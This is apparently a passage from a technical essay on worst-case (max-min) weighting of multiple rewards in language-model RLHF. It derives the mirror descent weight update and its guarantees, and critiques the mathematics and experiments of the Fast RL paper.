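A chi-squared ball is another way to limit the weights. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the definition, which for $K$ objectives and equal starting weights is the average of $\tfrac12(Kw_k-1)^2$. If this may not exceed $c$, and $c$ is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst weighted reward is

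$$\mathrm{mean}_k(J_k) - \sqrt{2c}\;\mathrm{std}_k(J_k).$$

This is the ordinary average minus a penalty for disparity. In the example, $c=0.1$ gives weights of 0.15, 0.33 and 0.52 and a value of 0.39.

Whether a ball is milder than the simplex depends largely on what the weights apply to. Sagawa and colleagues warn that optimising over a large ball around the distribution of individual training examples can train models for implausible worst cases. In their method, the adversary can shift all the weight, but only between a few groups.

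### Deriving the update

Moving straight to the worst-case weights tends to be unstable. In the example, all the training would go to harmlessness until it overtook helpfulness, then all of it to helpfulness, and so on. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

Mirror descent makes smaller moves. At each step $t$ it balances a lower weighted reward against the distance from the current weights:

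$$w^{t+1} = \arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\Big\{\eta\sum_k w_k J_k + \mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w^{t})\Big\}.$$

Mirror descent can use various measures of distance in place of the ordinary Euclidean one. As *Policy as Data* (2026) explains, choosing negative entropy as the underlying function makes the distance the KL divergence. To solve the problem, add a multiplier $\mu$ for the condition that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero:

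$$\eta J_k + \log\frac{w_k}{w_k^{t}} + 1 + \mu = 0.$$

So each new weight is $w_k^{t}e^{-\eta J_k}$ times a constant that is the same for all objectives. Rescaling the weights to sum to one fixes the constant:

$$w_k^{t+1} = \frac{w_k^{t}\,e^{-\eta J_k}}{\sum_j w_j^{t}\,e^{-\eta J_j}}.$$

The weight update has the same form as the policy update behind the covariance law, which multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta R}$. The difference is that the weights shift towards low rewards instead of high ones.

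With rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and a step size of 1, the multipliers are 0.449, 0.607 and 0.819. Starting from a third each, the weights become 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. If the rewards stay the same, each step multiplies the ratio of the harmlessness weight to the factuality weight by $e^{0.6}$, about 1.8. After five steps the weights are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79, and after ten the harmlessness weight is 0.95. These are the weights from the KL ball, with $b$ equal to the step size times the number of steps. A small step size or a short run therefore keeps the objective closer to an equally weighted average.

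With Euclidean distance instead of KL, the weights would be 0.03, 0.33 and 0.63 after one step and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 after two. By the fourth step, harmlessness would have all the weight. The KL version never sets a weight to exactly zero.

In a real run the rewards change, and the weights depend on the sum of all past rewards:

$$w_k^{T} \propto w_k^{0}\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{t<T} J_k^{t}\Big).$$

The weights therefore lag behind changes in the rewards. Suppose factuality and harmlessness swap rewards after the fifth step, so factuality now earns 0.2 and harmlessness 0.8. Their weights take another five steps to become equal. Until then, harmlessness has more weight than factuality, even though it now earns the highest reward. A larger step size does not shorten the delay, because it also increases the earlier imbalance.

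Group DRO makes the update one training example at a time. It multiplies the weight of the example's group by an exponential of the loss, rescales all the weights, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight. This changes the running time by less than 5%. Fast RL, a 2024 method for language models, applies a version of the same update to rewards.

### Which reward counts as worst

The update relies on reward levels being comparable. If a developer scores harmlessness out of 10 instead of out of 1, the 0.2 in the example becomes 2. The model behaves as before, but harmlessness now has the highest score, so its weight falls in one step from 0.33 to 0.11 instead of rising to 0.44. Adding 0.4 to the original harmlessness score would also make helpfulness the lowest-scoring objective. But adding the same constant to every reward has no effect, and doubling all the rewards is the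 same as doubling the step size.

Since reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) subtracts the average reward of a baseline policy. Doing this for each objective would remove the arbitrary zero point but not the difference in scale between objectives. It would also change the aim, since the worst objective would then be the one that has improved least over the baseline.

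Deliberately shifting a group's loss can be useful. Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding $C/\sqrt{n}$ to the loss of a group with $n$ examples. On the bird images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of $C$ was 2. At $C = 4$, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

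Even when two objectives have similar values, one can dominate because its gradient is larger. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) illustrates this with two losses that share an optimum and both start at about 2.1, but one is much steeper. Equal fixed weights took 1,201 steps to get close to the optimum and Group DRO took 823, because both reduced the steep loss first. A method that also used the size of the gradients took 265 steps.

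### The guarantee and its conditions

The update has a *no-regret* guarantee. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. After $T$ steps with $K$ objectives, whatever policies $\pi_t$ the training produces,

$$\frac1T\sum_t\sum_k w_k^{t}J_k(\pi_t)\;\le\;\min_k\frac1T\sum_t J_k(\pi_t)\;+\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is the average composite reward during training, which is at most slightly higher than the average reward on the worst single objective. The changing weights therefore do almost as well for the adversary as putting all the weight on that objective from the start. For three objectives and 1,000 steps, the best step size is about 0.09, which gives an error term of about 0.023. With a step size of 1, the error term would be at least 0.125.

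To say something about the policies, assume that each $\pi_t$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest composite reward possible under the current weights. The best max-min policy is one of the alternatives, and its composite reward is at least as high as its lowest reward. The left side is therefore at least the best possible minimum, less $\varepsilon$. It follows that

$$\min_k\frac1T\sum_t J_k(\pi_t)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\min_k J_k(\pi)\;-\;\varepsilon\;-\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta T}-\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

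If a system picked one of the 1,000 policies at random for each prompt, its lowest reward would be within $\varepsilon + 0.023$ of the best possible.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version that needs only one gradient step at a time instead of a near-optimal policy, but the losses must be convex in the parameters, which means roughly that they have a single valley. The losses, gradients and parameters must also be bounded. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over the run. The error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

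Neural policies meet only some of these conditions. Clipping the scores keeps rewards bounded, but keeping the policy near-optimal at every step is harder because PPO and GRPO usually take only a few small steps between updates to the reward weights. A model that has collapsed into four-token summaries may stay far from the best policy under any weights. The losses are also not convex in the parameters of a deep network, so averaging the parameters of several good models can produce a bad one.

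Developers also tend to deploy the last model, while the guarantee covers an average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simple game. One player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to lower it. If both take gradient steps at the same time, they circle the solution and drift outwards, by about 0.5% per step at a step size of 0.1. With small enough steps, their average position still approaches the solution.

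Li and colleagues reduce the circling with an "optimistic" update, which replaces the gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, an extrapolation from the last two gradients. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if policies are unrestricted, and, under further assumptions, that it converges to a point near the solution if policies are parameterised. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model with deliberately large step sizes, the optimistic version met its safety constraint, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. The proof is for a method that enforces a minimum level of safety, so it does not directly cover weights on the simplex, although these can circle for the same reason.

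A simpler precaution is to save models during training and keep the one with the highest minimum reward. Mandal and colleagues do something similar when they train reward models, keeping the best model from the run unless the reward is linear, in which case they average the parameters.

### Whether fixed weights can reach the same policy

Vári-Kakas and colleagues repeat a common argument for dynamic weighting, which is that fixed weights cannot reach balanced solutions in non-convex regions of the Pareto front. The front is the set of results where no reward can be raised without lowering another, and its non-convex regions are the parts that curve inward. Whether the argument applies to language models depends on which policies are possible.

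Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. If the model must always give the same response, the max-min choice is C. No fixed weighting selects C, because its composite reward is always 0.4, while either A or B always has one of at least 0.5.

But a language model can randomise. Giving A and B half the time each earns 0.5 on average on both objectives, which is better than C. In general, mixing two policies earns the same mixture of their rewards, so the Pareto front has no dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that optimising with fixed weights can find every Pareto optimal policy if policies may randomise, and gives an example with deterministic policies where it can't.

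A difficulty remains, because with equal weights "always A", "always B" and every mixture of the two have the same composite reward. The KL penalty breaks the tie. For a composite reward $R$, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives each response a third of the time and $\beta=0.1$, the policy for equal weights gives A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%. Both rewards average 0.48 under this policy, which is also the max-min policy.

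The result holds more generally. Let

$$L(\pi,w) = \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This function is linear in the weights and, if the policy may be any distribution over a finite set of responses, strictly concave in the policy. The minimax theorem then says that the order of the two choices does not matter:

$$\max_\pi\min_{w\in\Delta} L(\pi,w) = \min_{w\in\Delta}\max_\pi L(\pi,w).$$

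The max-min problem has a *saddle point*, a pair $(\pi^*, w^*)$ in which $w^*$ is the worst weighting for $\pi^*$ and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $w^*$. The KL penalty makes that best policy unique, so training to the optimum with the weights fixed at $w^*$ produces the max-min policy. Only objectives with the lowest reward under $\pi^*$ can have positive weight in $w^*$.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) states the problem in the same form but claims that the solution always puts all the weight on one reward. The example with three responses contradicts this, since its $w^*$ puts one half on each reward. For a fixed policy, one reward is always lowest or tied for lowest, so all the weight can go on it. But if all the weight went on helpfulness, the policy would move to A and harmlessness would become the lowest reward.

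In this idealised setting, fixed weights can reach any endpoint that dynamic weighting can. The advantage of dynamic weighting is that it searches for $w^*$ in a single run, while a developer using fixed weights would have to train a model for each candidate weighting. This can save a lot of work, because small errors in the weights can matter. In the example, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers harmlessness from 0.48 to 0.29. This sensitivity also means that beating equal weights is weak evidence for a max-min method. A stronger test would compare the method with tuned fixed weights.

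Training with $w^*$ may lower one reward for a while and still end at the max-min policy. This is consistent with the earlier example, where two rewards conflicted and no fixed weighting improved both throughout training.

### Limited parameters and imperfect training

Training cannot adjust a real model's response to each prompt independently, because all prompts share the same parameters. If no setting of the parameters reproduces a mixture of two policies, the front can have dents again. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies this in linear networks that learn several prediction tasks. When the network is too small for all the tasks, fixed weights can miss parts of the front. When it is wide enough, the front shrinks to a single point that any weights reach. Larger language models probably come closer to the unrestricted case, but their fronts won't shrink to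 a point, since no response can both refuse a dangerous request and fulfil it.

Sagawa and colleagues constructed a small example, with one parameter, two data points and non-convex losses, in which no fixed weighting finds the solution that minimises the worst loss. That solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting selects one with a worst loss of 1.0. They also compared minimising the worst loss with fixed weighting in practice, using weights that gave every group equal influence, however rare it was. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the worst group. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

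| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity photos | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Fixed weights came close to Group DRO on the images but did worse than ordinary training on the sentences, apparently because they gave a rare group too much weight. The study tried only one rule for setting the fixed weights, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

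When optimisation is imperfect, the order of events during training also affects the result. A weighting that leads to the max-min policy in theory might first push a model into a collapse from which it never recovers. Dynamic weights could avoid such a collapse and end up better than any fixed weighting, but they could also cause one, as Smooth Tchebycheff did on IFEval, where it ended with one-token responses.

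### Other choices for the adversary

The same mathematics works if the weights apply to something other than objectives, but the problem changes. When the weights apply to objectives, every reward is computed on the same response, so one batch of responses is enough to measure them all, and some conflicts between objectives are unavoidable.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the weights to groups of people, each with its own preference data. They derive the same multiplicative update and prove that it converges if training changes only the model's last layer. Their method includes the group's identity in the prompt, so the model can, in principle, give each group the answers it prefers instead of having to compromise between groups. They find no significant advantage over ordinary training when the groups have similar amounts of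 data and are about equally hard to learn.

The groups can also be tasks, such as mathematics and physics. Since their prompts do not overlap, an unrestricted policy could maximise reward on each task separately and would then be optimal under any weights. Weighting therefore matters only because the tasks share parameters, data and training time.

Single prompts can also be reweighted. Mandal and colleagues do this to prepare a model for prompts unlike those in its training data. In each batch, they find the weights that give the lowest average reward within a limited total variation distance of equal weights. This distance is the share of the weight that has to move. With ten prompts and a limit of 0.2, all the weight on the two prompts with the highest rewards moves to the one with the lowest, raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.3. In tests with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, this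 improved results on unfamiliar datasets, especially for reasoning. The theoretical guarantees require linear reward models and a simple class of policies.

An adversary can also choose the reward model, which protects against errors in the reward itself. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, the adversary looks for a reward model that scores the policy badly but still fits the human comparisons. A saddle-point argument reduces this problem to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) with an added term for imitating a baseline policy. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the measured one. The worst case is the measured reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference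 policy, and the penalty has more weight when the correlation is weaker. In five test environments where reward hacking can occur, policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those from an earlier method that also penalises moving away from the reference policy.

Guarding against the worst reward model can be too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, scored trained models with a separate "gold" reward that stood in for true quality. Maximising the worst-case reward reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Minimising the worst-case *regret* reached 1.43. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the highest reward any policy could earn under the same reward model, so a reward model that scores every response badly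 lowers the worst-case reward without necessarily raising the regret.

A developer can make the same change when balancing objectives. Suppose a model earns 0.8 for factuality and 0.2 for harmlessness, and training on each reward alone would reach 0.95 and 0.25. Harmlessness has the lower reward, but factuality has the larger shortfall, 0.15 against 0.05. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall. It avoids spending most of the training on an objective that can hardly improve, but it requires an estimate of the best attainable value for each reward.

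## Fast RL: how the method works and what its theorem shows

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the mirror descent update to the rewards of a language model. Their method, Fast RL (from "fair and stable"), trains the policy with PPO on a weighted sum of the rewards, and with each batch it moves weight towards the objectives that are doing worst.

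Much of the mathematics comes from earlier work by three of the same researchers. In *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning*, Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained a shared classifier on data that stayed on many separate devices, aiming for similar accuracy on every group in the data. In one test, the groups were types of clothing in small photos, and the devices held very different mixtures of them. Accuracy on the worst group was 67.7% with their method and 40.6% with ordinary training. Another max-min method, which updated its weights using Euclidean distance, reached 65.6%. The gap between the two max-min methods is small, and some of it may come from the momentum that Zhang and colleagues added to their updates.

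Fast RL replaces the groups with objectives and the losses with rewards. Because high losses are bad and high rewards are good, several signs in the mathematics have to flip, but in a few places the published paper doesn't flip them.

### One training step

Fast RL starts with a weight of $1/n$ on each of the $n$ rewards. It then repeats five steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward functions score the answers on every objective. Let $r_k$ be the batch average for objective $k$.
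2. The mirror descent update multiplies each weight $w_k$ by $e^{-\lambda r_k}$ and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here $\lambda$ is the step size, written $\eta$ in the general derivation.
3. Each answer gets a composite reward, $\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)$, using the new weights.
4. The KL penalty comes off the composite reward.
5. PPO updates the policy and the critic.

Li and colleagues illustrate these steps with an example about the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team. One answer scores 1.0 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and another scores 0.3 and 1.0. With equal weights, both have a composite reward of 0.65, so training favours neither.

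Suppose the policy gives the factual but incomplete answer three times out of four. The batch then averages about 0.83 for factuality and 0.48 for completeness. With $\lambda = 1$, one update changes the weights from 0.50 each to 0.41 on factuality and 0.59 on completeness. The composite reward becomes 0.59 for the factual answer and 0.71 for the complete one. If the critic predicts the batch average of 0.62, the two answers' advantages are about −0.03 and +0.09 before the KL penalty, and PPO makes the complete answer more likely.

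As the policy gives the complete answer more often, the two averages approach each other, and they meet at 0.65 when it gives each answer half the time. If the reference model also prefers the factual answer three to one, and the KL coefficient is 0.2, the balance point has a weight of 0.34 on factuality and 0.66 on completeness, rather than returning to 0.50 each, because completeness needs the extra weight to keep the policy away from the reference model.

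The weight update takes almost no computation. To update the weights, the adversary needs to know how the composite reward changes with each one. That rate of change is $r_k$, which the reward functions have already computed, so Fast RL needs no gradient calculation for the weights.

Changing the weights makes the composite reward harder for the critic to predict. In the example, the composite reward of the factual answer falls from 0.65 to 0.59 although the answer is the same. A critic trained on earlier batches will overestimate this reward, so PPO will lower the answer's probability more than it should. A small $\lambda$ keeps this error small because the weights change slowly enough for the critic to adjust.

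The PPO step in the published algorithm is also unusual, because it divides the current policy's probabilities by those of the reference model. PPO normally divides by those of the policy that generated the answers, as in the formula in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). The experiments clipped this ratio with a limit of 0.2, so under the published formula PPO would stop reinforcing a token once it was 20% more probable than under the reference model, however long training continued. The formula is probably a misprint, since the experiments built on existing PPO code.

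### Smoothing and priorities

Fast RL also includes a smoothing function to keep the weights from swinging between batches, and a bias term to let developers prioritise some objectives.

Smoothing is useful because a batch average is only an estimate. One of the dialogue rewards is 1 if an answer has the right intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. In a batch of 64, the size used for that task, the batch average of an objective whose true average is 0.5 will typically be off by about 0.06. With $\lambda = 1$, this error changes the objective's multiplier by about 6%. Over many batches the errors partly cancel, while a real gap between two rewards keeps adding up, so noise is most harmful when the rewards are close together.

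A developer could smooth the updates by using a running average of the rewards, or by squashing extreme rewards before they enter the exponential. Zhang and colleagues instead smooth the weights, moving them only part of the way to their newly computed values. They tested fractions of 0.3 and 0.5. In the Lakers example, a fraction of 0.3 would raise the weight on completeness from 0.50 to 0.53 instead of 0.59.

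The effect of a bias term depends on where it is added. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.2 from the harmlessness reward inside the exponential. Harmlessness then counts as 0.2 worse than it is in the update, so weight keeps shifting towards it until its reward is 0.2 above the others. This sets a target gap between rewards, and can also correct for reward models with different zero points. Adding 0.2 to the harmlessness weight and rescaling the weights to sum to one would instead guarantee harmlessness at least a sixth of the total weight, regardless of the rewards.

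Li and colleagues list no bias values or smoothing function in their hyperparameter tables, and their pseudocode has no bias term. The pseudocode divides the rewards by a temperature, which could soften the update, but the temperature is 1 and so has no effect. The experiments may well have used neither bias nor smoothing.

### Balance between answers and within answers

If the two Lakers answers are the only ones available, the best policy under the max-min objective is to give each one half the time. Both rewards then average 0.65, and any other mixture lowers one of those averages. But every user still gets an answer that scores 0.3 on one of the two rewards.

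The example now also includes a balanced answer that scores 0.6 on both objectives. The table compares three policies by the lower of their two average scores and by the average of each answer's lower score.

| Policy | Average factuality | Average completeness | Minimum of the averages | Average of each answer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the factual answer | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
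| Half factual, half complete | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** | 0.30 |
| Always the balanced answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

Fast RL aims to maximise the minimum of the average rewards, because Li and colleagues define each reward in their proofs as an expected value over the dataset. It would therefore train the model away from the balanced answer, which, like response C in the earlier example, scores lower than one of the lopsided answers under any weights.

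Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have studied this distinction for years. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the two criteria scalarised expected returns, where averaging comes first, and expected scalarised returns, where it comes last. With a fixed weighted sum they agree, but with a minimum they can favour different policies. In symbols,

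$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k r_k(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

*AETDICE* (2026), which studies both criteria, describes the one that averages first as promoting balance "at the expectation level". A high value on that criterion does not guarantee anything about a single answer.

The guide illustrates the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, the commuter can be late on some days as long as they are usually on time, so averages are enough. A developer who wants to limit total errors across a million answers is closer to this case. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well. Someone who asks a model one question about the Lakers is closer to this second case, since a more complete answer to somebody else does not help them.

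Taking the minimum within each answer is easy to implement because the developer trains on $\min_k r_k(x,y)$ directly and needs no weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* does this with several reward estimates that share one network. It aims to stop the policy from exploiting errors in any single estimate, but the same calculation would work for rewards that measure different objectives.

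However, this criterion can go wrong on safety. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions, a bare refusal might again score 1 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. A vague answer that gives some of the instructions and scores 0.4 on both has a higher minimum, although an equal-weight sum would correctly prefer the refusal. When objectives conflict on only some prompts, a good model should often score high on one objective and low on another for those prompts, and a minimum of averages allows this. The problem is smaller for factuality and completeness, because most questions have an answer that does reasonably well on both.

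The minimum can also apply to units smaller than an answer. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) use the example of staff who work with toxic substances. A large dose in one day can injure someone immediately, while small doses can add up to harm over a month or over years. A schedule that is safe on one timescale may be dangerous on another, and Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods wrongly force a choice between them.

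The same problem arises in text when reward models grade separate parts of an answer, as in Fast RL's question answering experiments. Suppose one sentence is correct but irrelevant, scoring 1 for correctness and 0 for relevance, and the next is relevant but wrong, scoring 0 and 1. The answer totals 1 on both objectives, so it looks balanced even though each sentence fails on one of them.

Fast RL has a practical advantage because, once the weights are set, its composite reward is an ordinary sum. The rewards for separate sentences add up, so the critic can predict the reward still to come. A minimum over an answer's totals can't be split by sentence. As the guide explains, the value of the remaining sentences then depends on the rewards already collected, which breaks the step-by-step calculation that many reinforcement learning methods rely on.

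### The mean-and-spread theorem

The main theorem in the Li and colleagues paper connects Fast RL's objective to disparity. For a fixed policy with average rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, let $\bar r$ be their mean. The theorem states that, under a condition on the weights, there is a constant $C > 0$ such that

$$\min_{w\in\Delta}\sum_k w_k r_k = \bar r - C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac1n\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

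The square root is the standard deviation of the rewards across objectives, used here to measure disparity instead of the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Zhang and colleagues proved the version for losses, which adds the standard deviation instead of subtracting it. They interpret the result as showing that their method improves average performance and makes it more uniform.

This interpretation would be right if $C$ were a fixed number, but it isn't. The left side of the equation is just the lowest reward, so

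$$C = \frac{\bar r - \min_k r_k}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}$$

whenever the rewards are not all equal. The value of $C$ depends on the rewards, and it changes by exactly the amount needed to make the equation true.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | $C$ | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

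Moving from the top row to the bottom row improves the average a lot and leaves the spread unchanged. Moving from the top row to the middle row improves both. But Fast RL's objective is 0.20 in every row, because max-min depends only on the lowest reward.

With two rewards, $C$ is always 1, because the standard deviation and the distance from the mean to the lower reward are both half the gap between the rewards. The objective is then exactly the mean minus the standard deviation. Raising the higher reward does not increase the objective, because the mean and the standard deviation rise by the same amount.

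Maximising the lowest reward often reduces the disparity between rewards, because the policy gives up some of its highest reward to raise its lowest. But if the lowest reward cannot improve, the objective provides no incentive to reduce the disparity.

The derivation goes back to *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016), where the constant does have a fixed value. Duchi and Namkoong wanted to protect models against chance variation in the training data, and their adversary must stay inside a chi-squared ball around equal weights. As with the ball described earlier, the constant is $\sqrt{2c}$, where $c$ is the limit the developer chooses. With $c = 0.125$, the constant is 0.5. The three rows of the table would then score 0.26, 0.38 and 0.46, so a better average would count even if the lowest reward stayed the same.

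Fast RL's stated objective has no such limit, so a developer who wants a fixed trade-off between mean and spread would have to add one.

### The condition and the bound

The theorem's condition is meant to keep the worst-case weights from becoming negative. Zhang and colleagues sensibly require the weights to be close enough to equal, but Li and colleagues print the inequality backwards, so their condition requires the opposite. Li and colleagues also give a formula for the worst-case weights that puts more weight on high rewards, which is correct for losses but not for rewards. Neither mistake makes the theorem false, because a suitable $C$ exists without any condition.

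The appendix has a more serious error in a second theorem, which puts an upper limit of $(n+1)/n$ on the size of $C$. If one of ten rewards is 0 and the other nine are 1, their mean is 0.9 and their standard deviation is 0.3. The lowest reward is 0, so $C$ must be $0.9/0.3 = 3$. The theorem's limit for ten rewards is 1.1, which would mean the lowest reward could not be below $0.9 - 1.1 \times 0.3 = 0.57$.

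To find the correct limit, write $u_k = w_k - 1/n$ for the difference between each weight and an equal share. These differences sum to zero, so

$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \bar r + \sum_k u_k (r_k-\bar r) \;\ge\; \bar r - \sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2},$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last square root equals $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation. Li and colleagues replace it with the standard deviation alone, which loses the factor of $\sqrt n$.

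The other square root is largest when one reward has all the weight. In general $\sum_k u_k^2 = \sum_k w_k^2 - 1/n$, which is then $1 - 1/n$. Multiplying the two factors gives

$$C \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{n} \;=\; \sqrt{n-1}.$$

The example with ten rewards reaches this limit exactly. $C$ also has a lower limit of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which it reaches when all the rewards are equal except one that is higher.

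| Number of rewards | Published limit on $C$ | Correct limit on $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 3.00 |

The published limit holds for two rewards but can fail for three or more, as it does for rewards of 0, 1 and 1. It also shrinks as a developer adds objectives, when it should grow. With more objectives, the worst one can fall further below the mean, measured in standard deviations, because a single bad reward has less effect on the mean. The limit would hold if "variance" meant the sum of the squared differences, but the paper defines it as their average.

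Li and colleagues conclude that their limit "guarantees stable learning across all scenarios". Even the corrected version does not support this, because it describes how far a weighted reward can be from the mean at one moment, not how the policy or the weights change from one batch to the next. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest reward, even in a run where the policy is getting worse.

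None of these errors affects the algorithm itself. The update needs only the fact that the worst weighted average equals the lowest reward.

### A plus sign in the pseudocode

The equation for the weights multiplies each one by $e^{-\lambda r_k}$, but the pseudocode in the appendix multiplies by $e^{+\lambda r_k}$. If $\lambda$ is positive, the pseudocode's version favours the objective with the highest reward.

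In the Lakers example, where the policy initially gives the factual answer three times out of four, the plus sign would change the weights to 0.59 on factuality and 0.41 on completeness. The factual answer would then have the higher composite reward, so the policy would give it more often and the factuality weight would rise again. Without a strong KL penalty, the model would end up giving only the factual but incomplete answer, which is the kind of dominance by one reward that Fast RL is supposed to prevent.

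The plus sign may be left over from the method of Zhang and colleagues, where it is correct because the update uses losses. It would also be harmless if $\lambda$ were negative in the code, but Li and colleagues do not report its value. The only $\lambda$ in their hyperparameter tables, 0.95, is a different parameter, which PPO uses to estimate advantages.

It is unclear which sign the experiments used. The paper's footnotes link to three code repositories, one for each group of experiments, but these belong to other research groups and are not releases of Fast RL. The main text, the equation and the stated aim all imply a minus sign, so a misprint in the pseudocode is the most likely explanation.

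The paper also doesn't give the size of $\lambda$, which affects how quickly the weights change. If three objectives keep earning 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, 1,000 updates leave the worst one with 44% of the weight when $\lambda = 0.001$ and 95% when $\lambda = 0.01$. Anyone reproducing Fast RL has to choose this value, and should also record the weights during training. If the weight on the lowest reward falls in the first few updates, the sign is wrong.

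## Fast RL against fixed weights on dialogue, question answering and safety

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared Fast RL with fixed weights on three tasks: everyday conversation, long answers to factual questions, and requests that might call for a refusal. Fast RL scored higher on nearly every measure. The gap was large only in dialogue, where the rewards had such different scales that better balance may not be the reason.

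### Dialogue with two, three and four rewards

The dialogue experiment follows a set-up from Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, reads up to five turns of a conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and writes the next one. The rewards are automatic metrics that compare its reply with the real one:

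- METEOR counts matching words and synonyms.
- The intent score checks whether a classifier assigns both replies the same purpose.
- BLEU counts matching runs of words.
- BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

Li and colleagues trained with the first two rewards, then the first three, then all four. They compared Fast RL with fixed-weight PPO and with Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained RL, which adjusts the weights to hold each reward near a target. Each method ran for 80 epochs with three random seeds. The evaluation score was the average of six other metrics, three for overlap with the real reply and three for variety and length.

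With two rewards, all three methods trained stably. Constrained RL became unstable when BLEU was one of the rewards, and with all four rewards only Fast RL remained stable. Fast RL also had the highest evaluation score in every setting.

The evaluation was not fully independent of the rewards, because one of its six metrics, SacreBLEU, is a standard implementation of BLEU. With three or four rewards, the models were therefore trained on something very close to part of the test. Each metric was also rescaled to the range that constrained RL covered in its runs, so a collapse in one of those runs would widen the scale for every method. Constrained RL's trouble with a third reward is not very surprising, since Moskovitz and colleagues had tested it only with METEOR and intent and had called for tests with more rewards.

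Performance tended to decline after about 75 epochs. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy had started to exploit the rewards despite the KL penalty. This fits the earlier study, where training on METEOR or intent alone without a KL penalty first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. Training stopped at epoch 80, so we don't know how far the score would have dropped.

The best evaluation score was also lower with three rewards than with two. Li and colleagues suspect that the rewards conflict, but BLEU and METEOR both give higher scores to replies that share words with the real one, so they should mostly agree. The scale of the rewards could also explain the lower score.

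### The effect of the BLEU scale

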